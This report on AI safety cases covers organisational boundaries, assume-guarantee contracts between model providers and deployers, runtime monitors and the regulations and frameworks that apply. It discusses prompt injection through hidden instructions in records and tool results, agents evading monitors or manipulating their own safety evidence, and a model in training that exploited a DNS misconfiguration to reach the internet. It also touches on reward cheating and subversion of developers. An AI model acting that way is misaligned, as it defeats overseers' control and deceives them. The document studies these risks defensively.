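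Mylius expects companies to object that STPA is slow, costly and subjective. On cost, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, so it is only indirect evidence for AI companies. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find the causes he identified. His study also has no control group of experts working without STPA, so it does not establish how much the method added.

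Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set the boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, studied coding agents inside a generic AI company. They based their description of the company on leading developers' public safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, and on laws in force.

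Carlucci and colleagues used three methods. One of them, STECA, looks for gaps in an early description of how people will govern a system. To apply it, the team built a control structure from the documents and recorded anything it needed that the documents left out. This produced about 50 findings. In particular, four control actions had no publicly named owner:

- keeping access policies up to date
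- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents.

The documents named a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but not one that can withdraw that approval. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so. Even if they have, an outside reviewer could not check a safety case that relied on somebody pausing the model. Risk assessments and quarterly summaries are also legal duties, so outsiders would expect to verify who is responsible for them.

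Using STPA, the team found, much as Mylius had, that staff could recognise a danger and still stop the agent too late because the company's decision procedure was slow. The third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in work can build up into harm even when nothing fails. At an AI company, exceptions to permissions might accumulate, and the number of code changes might grow while the review rules stay the same. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but the same pressure to work faster would push them all towards weaker control. FRAM is meant for observing real work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions, so they present these patterns as possibilities for developers to check, not as findings about any company.

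### The case against a wide boundary

One objection to including organisations is that there is no natural place to stop. The housing association depends on its funders, the funders on ministers and the ministers on voters. Carlucci and colleagues stop at the developer and treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder, because they think a joint analysis of the two would be too diffuse to produce useful requirements. This keeps the work manageable, but a company may then describe the theft of a dangerous model as a loss of intellectual property, when for everyone else it means the uncontrolled spread of the model.

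A boundary at the company's edge is easier to defend if the list of losses includes those outside the company. RobotCorp, an imaginary firm described by Barrett and colleagues, requires a very low risk of physical harm to its customers' employees as well as its own. It doesn't manage its customers' employees or vouch for their conduct, but its safety case has to cover harm to them. Applying Leveson's control rule to the listed losses can then limit which people and procedures belong inside the boundary.

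Another objection is that evidence about organisations is harder to check than evidence about models. Anyone with access can repeat a test of a model, but it is hard to know what would disprove a claim that a company has a strong safety culture. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those same processes. The argument rests partly on three past technological disasters. Disasters alone cannot show how often similar organisations avoid one, but the warning is plausible. Habli and colleagues note that a review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

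Some evidence about organisations is fairly concrete, however. Suppose a company's safety case relies on reviewers spending 20 minutes on each code change, and ten reviewers share 400 changes a week. Each reviewer needs about 13 hours a week for this work. A year later, twelve reviewers share 1,600 changes a week, so each would need more than 44 hours. The written policy is the same, but reviewers almost certainly no longer follow it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking workload, samples of review quality, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. They propose publishing summaries and giving an auditor the full data in confidence.

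Operators in other industries already provide evidence of this kind. In Britain, a nuclear operator must show that it has enough suitable staff and justify organisational changes that could affect safety. Railway operators need an approved safety management system. AI companies have begun to give outsiders some access too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside AI companies. Unlike the nuclear regulator, METR has no power to refuse a licence if the evidence is poor.

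The objection that a provider cannot assure its customers' staff is the strongest of the three. The provider doesn't hire, train or supervise them, and it may have thousands of customers. But if the provider's argument depends on those staff checking the agent's work, it still depends on them when the safety case leaves them out. Google DeepMind's scheming case had this problem even with the company's own staff, because it relied on human oversight that the published argument barely described.

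The provider can instead state its assumptions exactly. For the repairs agent, it might assume that a trained person reads any message about gas, smoke or flooding within 15 minutes. The housing association can check this from its records. If the association cannot meet the condition, the provider's argument does not cover that use, and the association has to find another control or keep emergencies away from the agent.

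### Which claims need the organisation

To decide whether an organisation belongs inside the boundary, an author can imagine that its people and rules change while the model and software stay the same. If the claim could then become false, the author has to include the organisation or state an assumption about it. For example, the claim that a set of weights lacks certain knowledge would remain true, so the developer's organisation is not part of the system that claim describes. The developer's competence and honesty still affect how far a reader should trust the tests.

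If a developer claims that it can stop its own internal agents in time, the system boundary has to include the organisation, because the users, reviewers and managers all work for the company. The developer also needs evidence about the organisation early. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

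For a claim about misuse of a public service, the author has to include the provider's staff who investigate alerts and close accounts, but can leave out most customers. For the claim that tenants with a gas leak get help within an hour, the author has to include the housing association, whose managers set the workloads and can produce the repair records. The slanted chatbot is a harder case because no single customer would see enough conversations to notice the effect on an election. The provider might have the data to look for that effect, but voters also get their views from newspapers, friends and other chatbots, none of which the provider controls.

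## Contracts between a model and its deployment

A model provider that cannot vouch for its customers can still write down what it needs from them and what it promises in return. Engineers call such a statement an assume-guarantee contract. The idea comes from the design of embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars, where a manufacturer combines parts from separate suppliers. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) presents these technical contracts as a complement to the legal ones. They give each supplier the information it needs to build its part alone and specify what the manufacturer can rely on when it combines the parts.

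Researchers have developed several versions of the idea. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) relates them to a single abstract theory and works through examples, including the timing of car software.

### Meeting a contract

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is an assumption about a component's surroundings and *G* is a guarantee about the component's behavior. A component meets the contract if *G* holds in every possible run where *A* holds, written *A* ⇒ *G*.

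Suppose a hospital uses an agent, built on a hosted model, to summarise patient records for doctors. This example and its numbers are invented. The provider's contract might be:

- *A*: every document that the hospital passes to the model belongs to the patient named in the request.
- *G*: the summary contains nothing about any other patient.

A clerk then files a letter about Mrs Jones under Mr Smith's name, and the summary lists her penicillin allergy as his. The model has still met its contract, because the assumption *A* was false, and the contract places no limit on what the component may do once an assumption fails.

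A provider can therefore make any contract easier to meet by adding assumptions. If no environment could satisfy *A*, every component, even a broken one, would meet the contract. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, follow Benveniste and colleagues in ruling out such cases. They call a contract compatible if some environment could satisfy its assumptions, and consistent if some component could meet it. Both tests are weak. For example, the assumption that no document contains an error passes the compatibility test because a hospital with perfect records is logically possible, but no real hospital could use a contract that depended on that assumption.

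### Replacing one part and joining two

Contracts can tell an engineer when one component may safely replace another. The relation is called refinement, and Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, define it as follows. A contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) refines (*A*₂, *G*₂) if

*A*₂ ⇒ *A*₁ and (*A*₁ ⇒ *G*₁) ⇒ (*A*₂ ⇒ *G*₂).

A new contract refines an old one if its assumptions are the same or weaker and its guarantee is at least as strong wherever the old contract applied. If the hospital's model works only with typed letters, a new version that also reads handwriting and mixes up no more patients is a refinement. A version that mixes up fewer patients but needs every letter in a standard template is not a refinement, even if it scores better in every test, because the hospital would have to change its records before it could rely on the new guarantee.

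Engineers join contracts by composition. If two components meet (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂), the system made from them meets a contract whose guarantee and assumption are

*G* = (*A*₁ ⇒ *G*₁) ∧ (*A*₂ ⇒ *G*₂)

*A* = (*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂) ∨ ¬*G*.

The formula for *G* means that each part meets its own guarantee. The formula for *A* means that the outside world has to supply only what the parts do not supply to each other. The term ¬*G* covers only runs in which a part breaks its own contract, so it adds no runs when every part meets its contract.

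The hospital's retrieval program assumes that the doctor has entered the right patient number, and it guarantees that every document it returns belongs to that patient. The model's contract assumes this guarantee. The combined system therefore assumes only that the patient number is right, and it guarantees a summary without anyone else's information. If clerks misfile letters, the retrieval program cannot meet its guarantee, so the hospital has to improve the filing or add a check to the program.

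The aim, as Quinton, Graf and Passerone (2010) describe it in *Contract-Based Reasoning*, is to divide the system's contract among its parts so that if each team meets its own contract, the assembled system meets the whole. However, *Composite Contract Enforcement in Hierarchical Component Systems* points out that the contract for an assembly can depend on guarantees that its parts do not expose. For example, a model provider might run a filter that it prefers not to describe. If the hospital's safety depends on that filter, the hospital needs a promise about what the filter does, but not about how it works.

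### When each side relies on the other

Suppose the agent also writes notes into the records it will read later. The provider is worried about hidden instructions, meaning text that could make the model do something the doctor did not ask for. The provider guarantees that the model writes none, assuming the records contain none, while the hospital guarantees that the records contain none, assuming the model writes none.

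Each side's guarantee is the other's assumption, so the two contracts together do not establish that the records are clean. The records could be full of hidden instructions, in which case both assumptions would be false and neither side would have broken its contract. "If *X* then *Y*" and "if *Y* then *X*" do not together imply that *X* and *Y* are true.

Engineers avoid the circle by putting the promises in order of time. Let *R*ₙ mean that the records are clean before task *n*, and *N*ₙ that the note written during task *n* is clean. The argument then needs three facts:

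- *R*₁: the records are clean at the start.
- *R*ₙ ⇒ *N*ₙ: from clean records, the model writes a clean note.
- *R*ₙ ∧ *N*ₙ ⇒ *R*ₙ₊₁: a clean note added to clean records leaves them clean.

The records are clean before task 1, so the first note is clean, which means the records are still clean before task 2, and so on. Each side relies only on promises the other has already kept. The list also shows that the hospital has to prove that somebody checked the records at the start and that no other text, including letters from other hospitals, is added without a check.

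The method works when any breach of a promise would happen at a definite moment, because the argument rules out a first breach. It does not work for a promise that something will eventually happen. For example, if two agents each promise to reply once the other has replied, both can keep their promises by staying silent forever.

The argument that the records stay clean also gets weaker if each step can fail. Suppose that on each task the model has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a hidden instruction from clean records. After 10,000 tasks, these upper limits add up to 1, so the argument no longer guarantees anything about the records. A hospital with 5,000 tasks a day would reach that point in two days. It would need to scan the records regularly so that the argument could start again from a checked state.

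### Adding up the chances of failure

No language model keeps a useful promise every time, so its contract needs probabilities. Let *d* be the most often that the assumptions fail, as a share of tasks, and *e* the most often that the guarantee fails on tasks where the assumptions hold. Whenever the summary contains another patient's information, either the assumptions failed or they held and the model failed anyway. Therefore

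P(failure) ≤ *d* + *e*.

The bound holds even if the two kinds of failure are not independent. Suppose the provider has shown that *e* is 1 in 10,000, and the hospital's audits show that *d* is 1 in 1,000. The bound is then 1.1 failures per 1,000 tasks, or an average of at most 5.5 failures a day at 5,000 tasks a day. About 91% of the bound comes from the hospital's side.

| Change | *e*, per 1,000 tasks | *d*, per 1,000 tasks | Bound, per 1,000 tasks |
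|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| The provider makes the model ten times more reliable | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| The hospital halves its filing errors | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The hospital cuts its filing errors to a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A much better model would reduce the bound by about 8%, while halving the filing errors would reduce it by 45%. If the hospital compared models only by their error rates, it could spend a lot of money for a very small reduction in the bound.

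The bound may be too pessimistic, because it treats every broken assumption as a failure. The model might leave out a letter that has the wrong name on it. If only one misfiled letter in 20 affected a summary, the bound would fall to 0.15 per 1,000, and two-thirds of it would come from the model. But the hospital would need evidence for the one-in-20 figure, and the provider's tests would not supply it, because they used correctly filed letters.

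Evidence for the model's side also requires many tests. To be 95% confident that *e* is below 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 test summaries without a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hospital could instead test the assembled system, and about 2,700 tasks without a failure would support the same overall bound of 1.1 in 1,000. A single hospital that never changes anything would need fewer tests this way. The contract becomes worthwhile when hundreds of customers can reuse the provider's tests, or when a hospital changes its filing system and wants to retest only that.

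Vin and colleagues use an equivalent rule for combining test results. If two components meet their contracts with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both do so with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. For the hospital this is 0.9999 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.9989. Vin and colleagues assume that the pieces of evidence are independent and multiply the confidence levels, so two results at 95% confidence give a combined result at about 90%.

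The rule works well for reliable parts but can be useless for unreliable ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, by the independent researchers Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), gives the example of four agents that each meet their contracts 75% of the time. The guaranteed success rate for the chain is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. Multiplying the rates would give 32%, but that requires the agents to fail independently. The paper reports a test of this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the agents were copies of one model and either failed, both failed 90% of the time. The link between failures was significantly weaker when the agents were different models.

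Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend measuring how often agents succeed on the same tasks, then calculating the lowest success rate that fits those measurements. For one chain of four agents, data on individual agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of only 24.6%. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%, without assuming that the agents' successes are independent. They say such a result applies only to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test. A hospital that adds a new kind of document therefore needs further evidence to keep using the old figure.

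### Safety cases in modules

The hospital receives a provider's evidence through a safety case, so the safety case also needs parts that fit together. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw safety arguments, with a box for each claim, or "goal". An extension to GSN lets authors divide a large argument into modules.

Each module has an interface, which lists the claims it offers to other modules, the context in which those claims hold, and the claims it needs from them. An author can use a claim from another module by adding an "away goal", a box that repeats the claim and names the module that supports it. For example, the hospital could use the provider's claim that the model mixes up patients in at most 1 in 10,000 summaries, and the reader would find the supporting tests in the provider's module.

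When the hospital relies on a provider's claim, it must support the assumptions behind that claim. If the provider assumes that every document belongs to the right patient, the hospital's module must claim this and support it with the hospital's own audits. The hospital must also check that its context matches the one the provider tested. If the provider tested English letters and a third of the hospital's letters are in Welsh, the claim does not yet cover the Welsh letters. The two may also define terms differently. For example, the provider may count only names and numbers as "information about another patient", while the hospital also counts diagnoses.

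A modular argument is easier to update, because the provider can replace its tests without affecting the hospital's module, as long as the interface stays the same. But there can still be hazards that no module covers. Suppose a summary contains only Mr Smith's information but leaves out his penicillin allergy. The provider never promised that summaries would be complete, and the hospital's module might cover only mix-ups between patients. Somebody has to examine the whole hospital system for hazards before deciding which of the provider's claims to rely on.

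### Component cases from developers

Barrett and colleagues propose that model developers routinely supply component cases. Without these cases, millions of users of a general-purpose technology would each have to design controls and prove that they work, which Barrett and colleagues call "a major structural problem". They want a component case to include three things, all tied to an identified configuration or to stated conditions of use.

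A contract starts with safety application conditions, which are the assumptions under which the developer's claim holds and the duties those assumptions place on the integrator. Industrial, car and railway standards already require something similar for components built without a particular system in mind. For the hospital, a condition might be that the agent's credentials give it access to only one patient's record at a time.

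Failure and vulnerability analysis describes how the model can fail and how someone might attack it. It includes enough reliability data for the integrator to judge how often its own controls will have to respond. Without this analysis, the hospital would have to discover for itself that the model tends to merge information about two patients with the same surname.

If an integrator's safety case treats the agent as a possible adversary, the integrator has to estimate how skilled the agent would be at evading controls, and calibration data helps with that estimate. The hospital could use results on how often the model got past a particular kind of monitor with particular tools, but not a general statement that the model is poor at deception.

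Google DeepMind's scheming case could not serve this purpose, because it relied on Google's own oversight and had unresolved defeaters, which a customer would inherit along with the claim. A pure inability claim, or a claim that the model is aligned in every deployment, would have almost no assumptions, so an integrator could use it without first proving anything about its own controls. But such claims are hard to defend for the most capable models.

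Developers will probably have to offer contracts that make substantial assumptions about deployment, and they have an incentive to add too many. A developer could require "adequate human review of all output" and then treat every accident as a breach by the customer. To guard against this, a buyer could ask how an ordinary customer would check that it meets each assumption, and what share of customers currently do. If hardly any hospitals can review every summary, the guarantee has little value to hospitals, however good the model is.

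A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could also help attackers. Developers could share the sensitive parts in confidence, but a small clinic deploying the model may have no one able to assess them.

### Whether a language model can meet a contract

Contracts work best for components with a narrow job and precise inputs. A language model has neither, and its guarantee is hard to write down. The hospital cannot specify one correct summary of a record, because many different summaries would be good. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a contract for an agent should define a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include a partial answer with its limits stated or a decision to pass the case to a person. The hospital could then accept "I cannot tell which patient this letter concerns" as a success.

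Bhardwaj and colleagues also allow for small mistakes by dividing the contract's rules into hard and soft ones. An agent meets the contract if, with at least a stated probability, it breaks no hard rule during a session and recovers from any serious lapse in the soft rules within a set number of steps. At the hospital, opening another patient's record would break a hard rule, while using an abbreviation the doctors dislike would break a soft one.

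The period covered by a guarantee matters too. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a hard rule at each step, its chance of breaking one during a 200-step session can be as high as 2%. A hospital that mistook the per-step figure for a per-session rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 200.

Assumptions about ordinary language are harder to enforce. A contract may assume that the documents contain no instructions to the model, but a surgeon's letter may say "Please stop the warfarin five days before the operation", which is a proper instruction to a doctor. A program that deleted every instruction would remove vital information, and one that tried to delete only instructions to the model would have to understand the letter. That may require another language model, which would need its own contract.

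The most serious difficulty is that an attacker may choose the input. The probabilities so far describe how often something happens in ordinary work. Suppose an unusual phrase that occurs by chance in one letter in ten million makes the model reveal information. The provider's 30,000 tests would almost certainly miss it and would support a very low value for *e*. An attacker who discovered the phrase could put it in every letter, and the model would fail every time. Against an attacker, the guarantee has to hold for the worst input the assumptions allow, and random testing gives little evidence that it does.

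The hospital does better to add an assumption it can enforce than to assume that nobody will try to deceive the model, which is false for any system that reads outside mail. For example, it could assume that the agent can read only one patient's record and can send text only to that patient's doctor. An attacker might still spoil a summary, but could not use the agent to send a thousand records to an outside address.

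Vin and colleagues show how a contract for a whole system can hold even if one learned component has no contract. They modelled an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar was accurate if the car in front was wide enough, and the laser was accurate when there was no rain or snow. The third sensor was a camera with machine-learning software, for which they assumed no guarantee. The system used the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser readings are both within the permitted error, the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading.

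They proved this part of the argument and tested the system only in conditions where the radar or laser might fail. For the same amount of computation, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the system as a whole. They used a simplified simulation and left the difference between simulated and real roads for later work. The method also needs other components that can do the same job reliably. The hospital has such a component for patient numbers, which an ordinary program can compare, but not for judging whether a summary conveys the meaning of a ten-page letter.

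### Checking assumptions during use

If nobody can establish in advance that an assumption will hold, a program can check it on every task and stop the agent when the assumption fails. The hospital could compare the patient number on each document with the number in the request before the model sees either. If this caught 90% of misfiled documents, the undetected part of *d* would fall from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 tasks, and the bound from 1.1 to 0.2, without any change to the model.

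Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls against contracts about the order, number and content of calls. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may do. It might guarantee that the agent gets approval before giving a refund, and that no refund exceeds $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, the monitor blocks the call. It also reports whether an assumption or a guarantee failed, so the operator knows whether to investigate the agent's surroundings or the agent itself.

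ContrAgent was tested on simulated customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and hotels. Some requests were permitted and others were not. The table shows the results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Another language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
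| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The monitor's rules do not depend on the model, so an integrator could keep the same contract library when it changed models. However, the benchmark supplied its rules as a structured set of conditions, while a hospital would have to extract them from policy documents written for people. Two of the researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software they developed into ContrAgent.

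The results against attackers were weaker. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models in which someone had hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. The monitor reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. It used benchmark information about which recipients were legitimate for each task, which a real operator would have to get elsewhere. A version that learned from the attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on the same attacks, so the result is not evidence that it would stop new ones.

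Stopping the agent can also cause harm. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, a hospital with 5,000 tasks a day would stop about 40 harmless ones. In an emergency, a missing summary could be as dangerous as a wrong one. The contract therefore needs to specify what happens after a stop, such as showing the doctor the original documents with a clear warning, and the hospital needs to show that this fallback is safe enough.

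*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cites Schneider's result that a monitor, which watches a program and can stop it, can enforce a promise only if a breach would show in the steps the program has taken so far. "No summary leaves the hospital's network" meets this condition, but "A doctor will eventually read every summary" does not, because a doctor might still read an unread summary tomorrow. The hospital can solve this by setting a deadline of, say, four hours, so that the monitor can raise an alarm if a summary is still unread by then.

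Some breaches go undetected even with a deadline. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that can verify that an agent obtained and used an approval, but not that the reviewer judged correctly. If the hospital's contract assumes careful review, approval records support only part of that assumption. The hospital could plant a few errors in the summaries and count how many the reviewers find.

The agent must not be able to alter the evidence for its own contract either. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system inside an organisation could in principle manipulate the safety case or the people who review it. If the hospital's agent can edit the audit log, a log without errors proves very little. The monitor should therefore keep its records somewhere the agent cannot write to.

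Finally, much of the harm from a language model can come through words alone. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others worked through the text of its reply. The hospital's summaries are also text, and a doctor may act on a wrong one before any program could find the mistake. A monitor can confirm that the agent opened the right record and sent the summary to the right doctor, but the hospital still needs someone to check the summaries' accuracy by comparing a sample of them with the original letters.

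## What laws and company frameworks take as the object

A hospital and a model provider can divide responsibility by contract, but legislators and AI companies have already set some of the boundaries. The most explicit is in the European Union's AI Act, which defines general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems and gives the providers of each different duties.

### Model and system in the EU AI Act

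The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems (SpringLex, *Article 3 Definitions*). It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

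Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, distinguishes models from AI systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Adding a chat window is therefore enough to turn a model into a system, and an agent that pays a company's invoices is also a system.

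AI agents have no separate category. The European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it.

A provider's duties for a model start when it places the model on the market and continue when the model is part of a system. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The recital also exempts a model used only for internal processes, if they are not essential to a product for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. This exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which must always meet their obligations. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place under rules built around release because it came from a developer's internal tests.

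The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models and others with equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how people use it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding", none of which is a property of the weights.

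### The Code of Practice

Providers of these models can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice. The chapter is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the companies that sign recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". They also accept that their assessments should cover the design of the system around the model, the computation it can use at run time and "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

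The duty therefore attaches to the model, but testing only the bare model would not meet the chapter's requirements. How much more a provider has to assess depends on what is "reasonably foreseeable". Any provider can foresee that customers will add web search, but it is less clear whether a provider should foresee a particular plugin that somebody publishes a year after release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code and California's law. Its highest tier for hacking describes what "a tool-augmented model" can do. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability because scaffolds keep improving. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, it thinks monitoring the deployed system may work better than testing the model beforehand.

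The framework is less clear about other companies' products. OpenAI will update its report on a model if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. One example it gives is a change in the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems". The examples also include a serious incident but not a customer's integration, so if a customer connected the model to something dangerous, an update would be most certain after a serious incident.

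### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines frontier models by training computation, but it places most of its duties on the developer. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer's main duty is to publish a transparency report by the time of release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk across their frontier models.

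The law also requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", with respect to risks from models that circumvent oversight. A reviewer reading it as a safety case would still need to know which internal uses it leaves out.

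Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, so it should apply to internal use in much the same way. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | What the duties attach to | Internal use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Each model, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Some purely internal use is exempt, but never for models with systemic risk | In force |
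| EU rules for high-risk systems | A system and its intended purpose | Covered, for example when a firm ranks its own job applicants | Postponed |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with a report for each new frontier model | Covered by the framework and the summaries | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, as in California | Covered in much the same way | Main duties start in January 2027 |

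The postponement matters because the second row contains most of the EU's duties for particular uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new starting dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The EU already bans some uses of AI systems, but for most high-risk products, only its rules for models apply so far.

Older laws don't depend on the distinction between a model and a system. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that every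 major laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single it out. The allegations are unproven. Claims like these concern the company's conduct, so a court could decide them without settling whether the agents were a model or a system.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company relies on alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring to different degrees at each stage.

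The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI now keeps the training environments of its frontier models off the live internet, behind restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries. But on 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control room that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. A safety case that relied on this control would have to include that infrastructure.

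In internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Containment protects less here because employees have deliberately opened connections to the outside, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring, particularly to stop a model from leaking data. Tests from the research stage are not enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss unwanted actions by a model that works alone for a long time.

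After public release, OpenAI focuses on misuse and misalignment at scale. The system then includes the public safeguards, the access tiers and a large number of users outside the company.

A sound safety argument for one stage could be almost useless for the next, even if the weights are the same. Suppose the harm is the theft of a company's source code. In research, the model should have no way to reach the code, so the safety case is mainly about isolation. In internal deployment, an engineer has given the model access to OpenAI's code, so the safety case must include evidence that the model will not send the code elsewhere and that somebody will notice if it tries. After release, the code belongs to a customer, and OpenAI may not know what the customer has connected to the model or who else can read the code.

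### Safety cases for training

The weights also change during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training favours whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a "north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

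A safety case for a finished model can identify the weights by version. A training run produces new weights at every update, so a safety case for the run has to cover weights that do not exist yet. The practical choice is to make the case about the run itself, including its data, graders, sandbox, monitors and staff. OpenAI's guidelines mostly deal with these components.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should hide its step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read it. They should also attack their own sandboxes, and every service the model could access during training, to find gaps. Under the guidelines, a service such as an internet cache is inside the boundary, and OpenAI's package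 manager also belonged there in July.

The system boundary also includes people. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) reports that another member of staff writes a dissent report looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, and they do not cover internal or external deployment.

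Outside assessors have also begun to look at the earlier stages. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, whose first assessments are to focus on training and internal use. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

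- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

All four support the idea that a model is not working against its developer, but the first is about a training process, the second about a model under test, and the third about a record of use inside one company. The fourth depends on the monitors as well as the model, so a new monitor could change the answer to it without affecting the first. A new training run would require reassessing all four.

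### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Google DeepMind's framework

Anthropic's framework covers a much wider object. In February 2026, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk, replaced a system of fixed safety levels. Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with an overall picture of risk, including threat models, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. Anthropic still assesses each model at release, and must also describe how the new model changes the last report. For some internal models, it must provide this description within 30 days of realising that one is needed.

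This is a change from an earlier commitment to write risk reports for all future models that advance the frontier, which an Anthropic speaker described in a talk published as *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. That commitment would have tied each report to a model.

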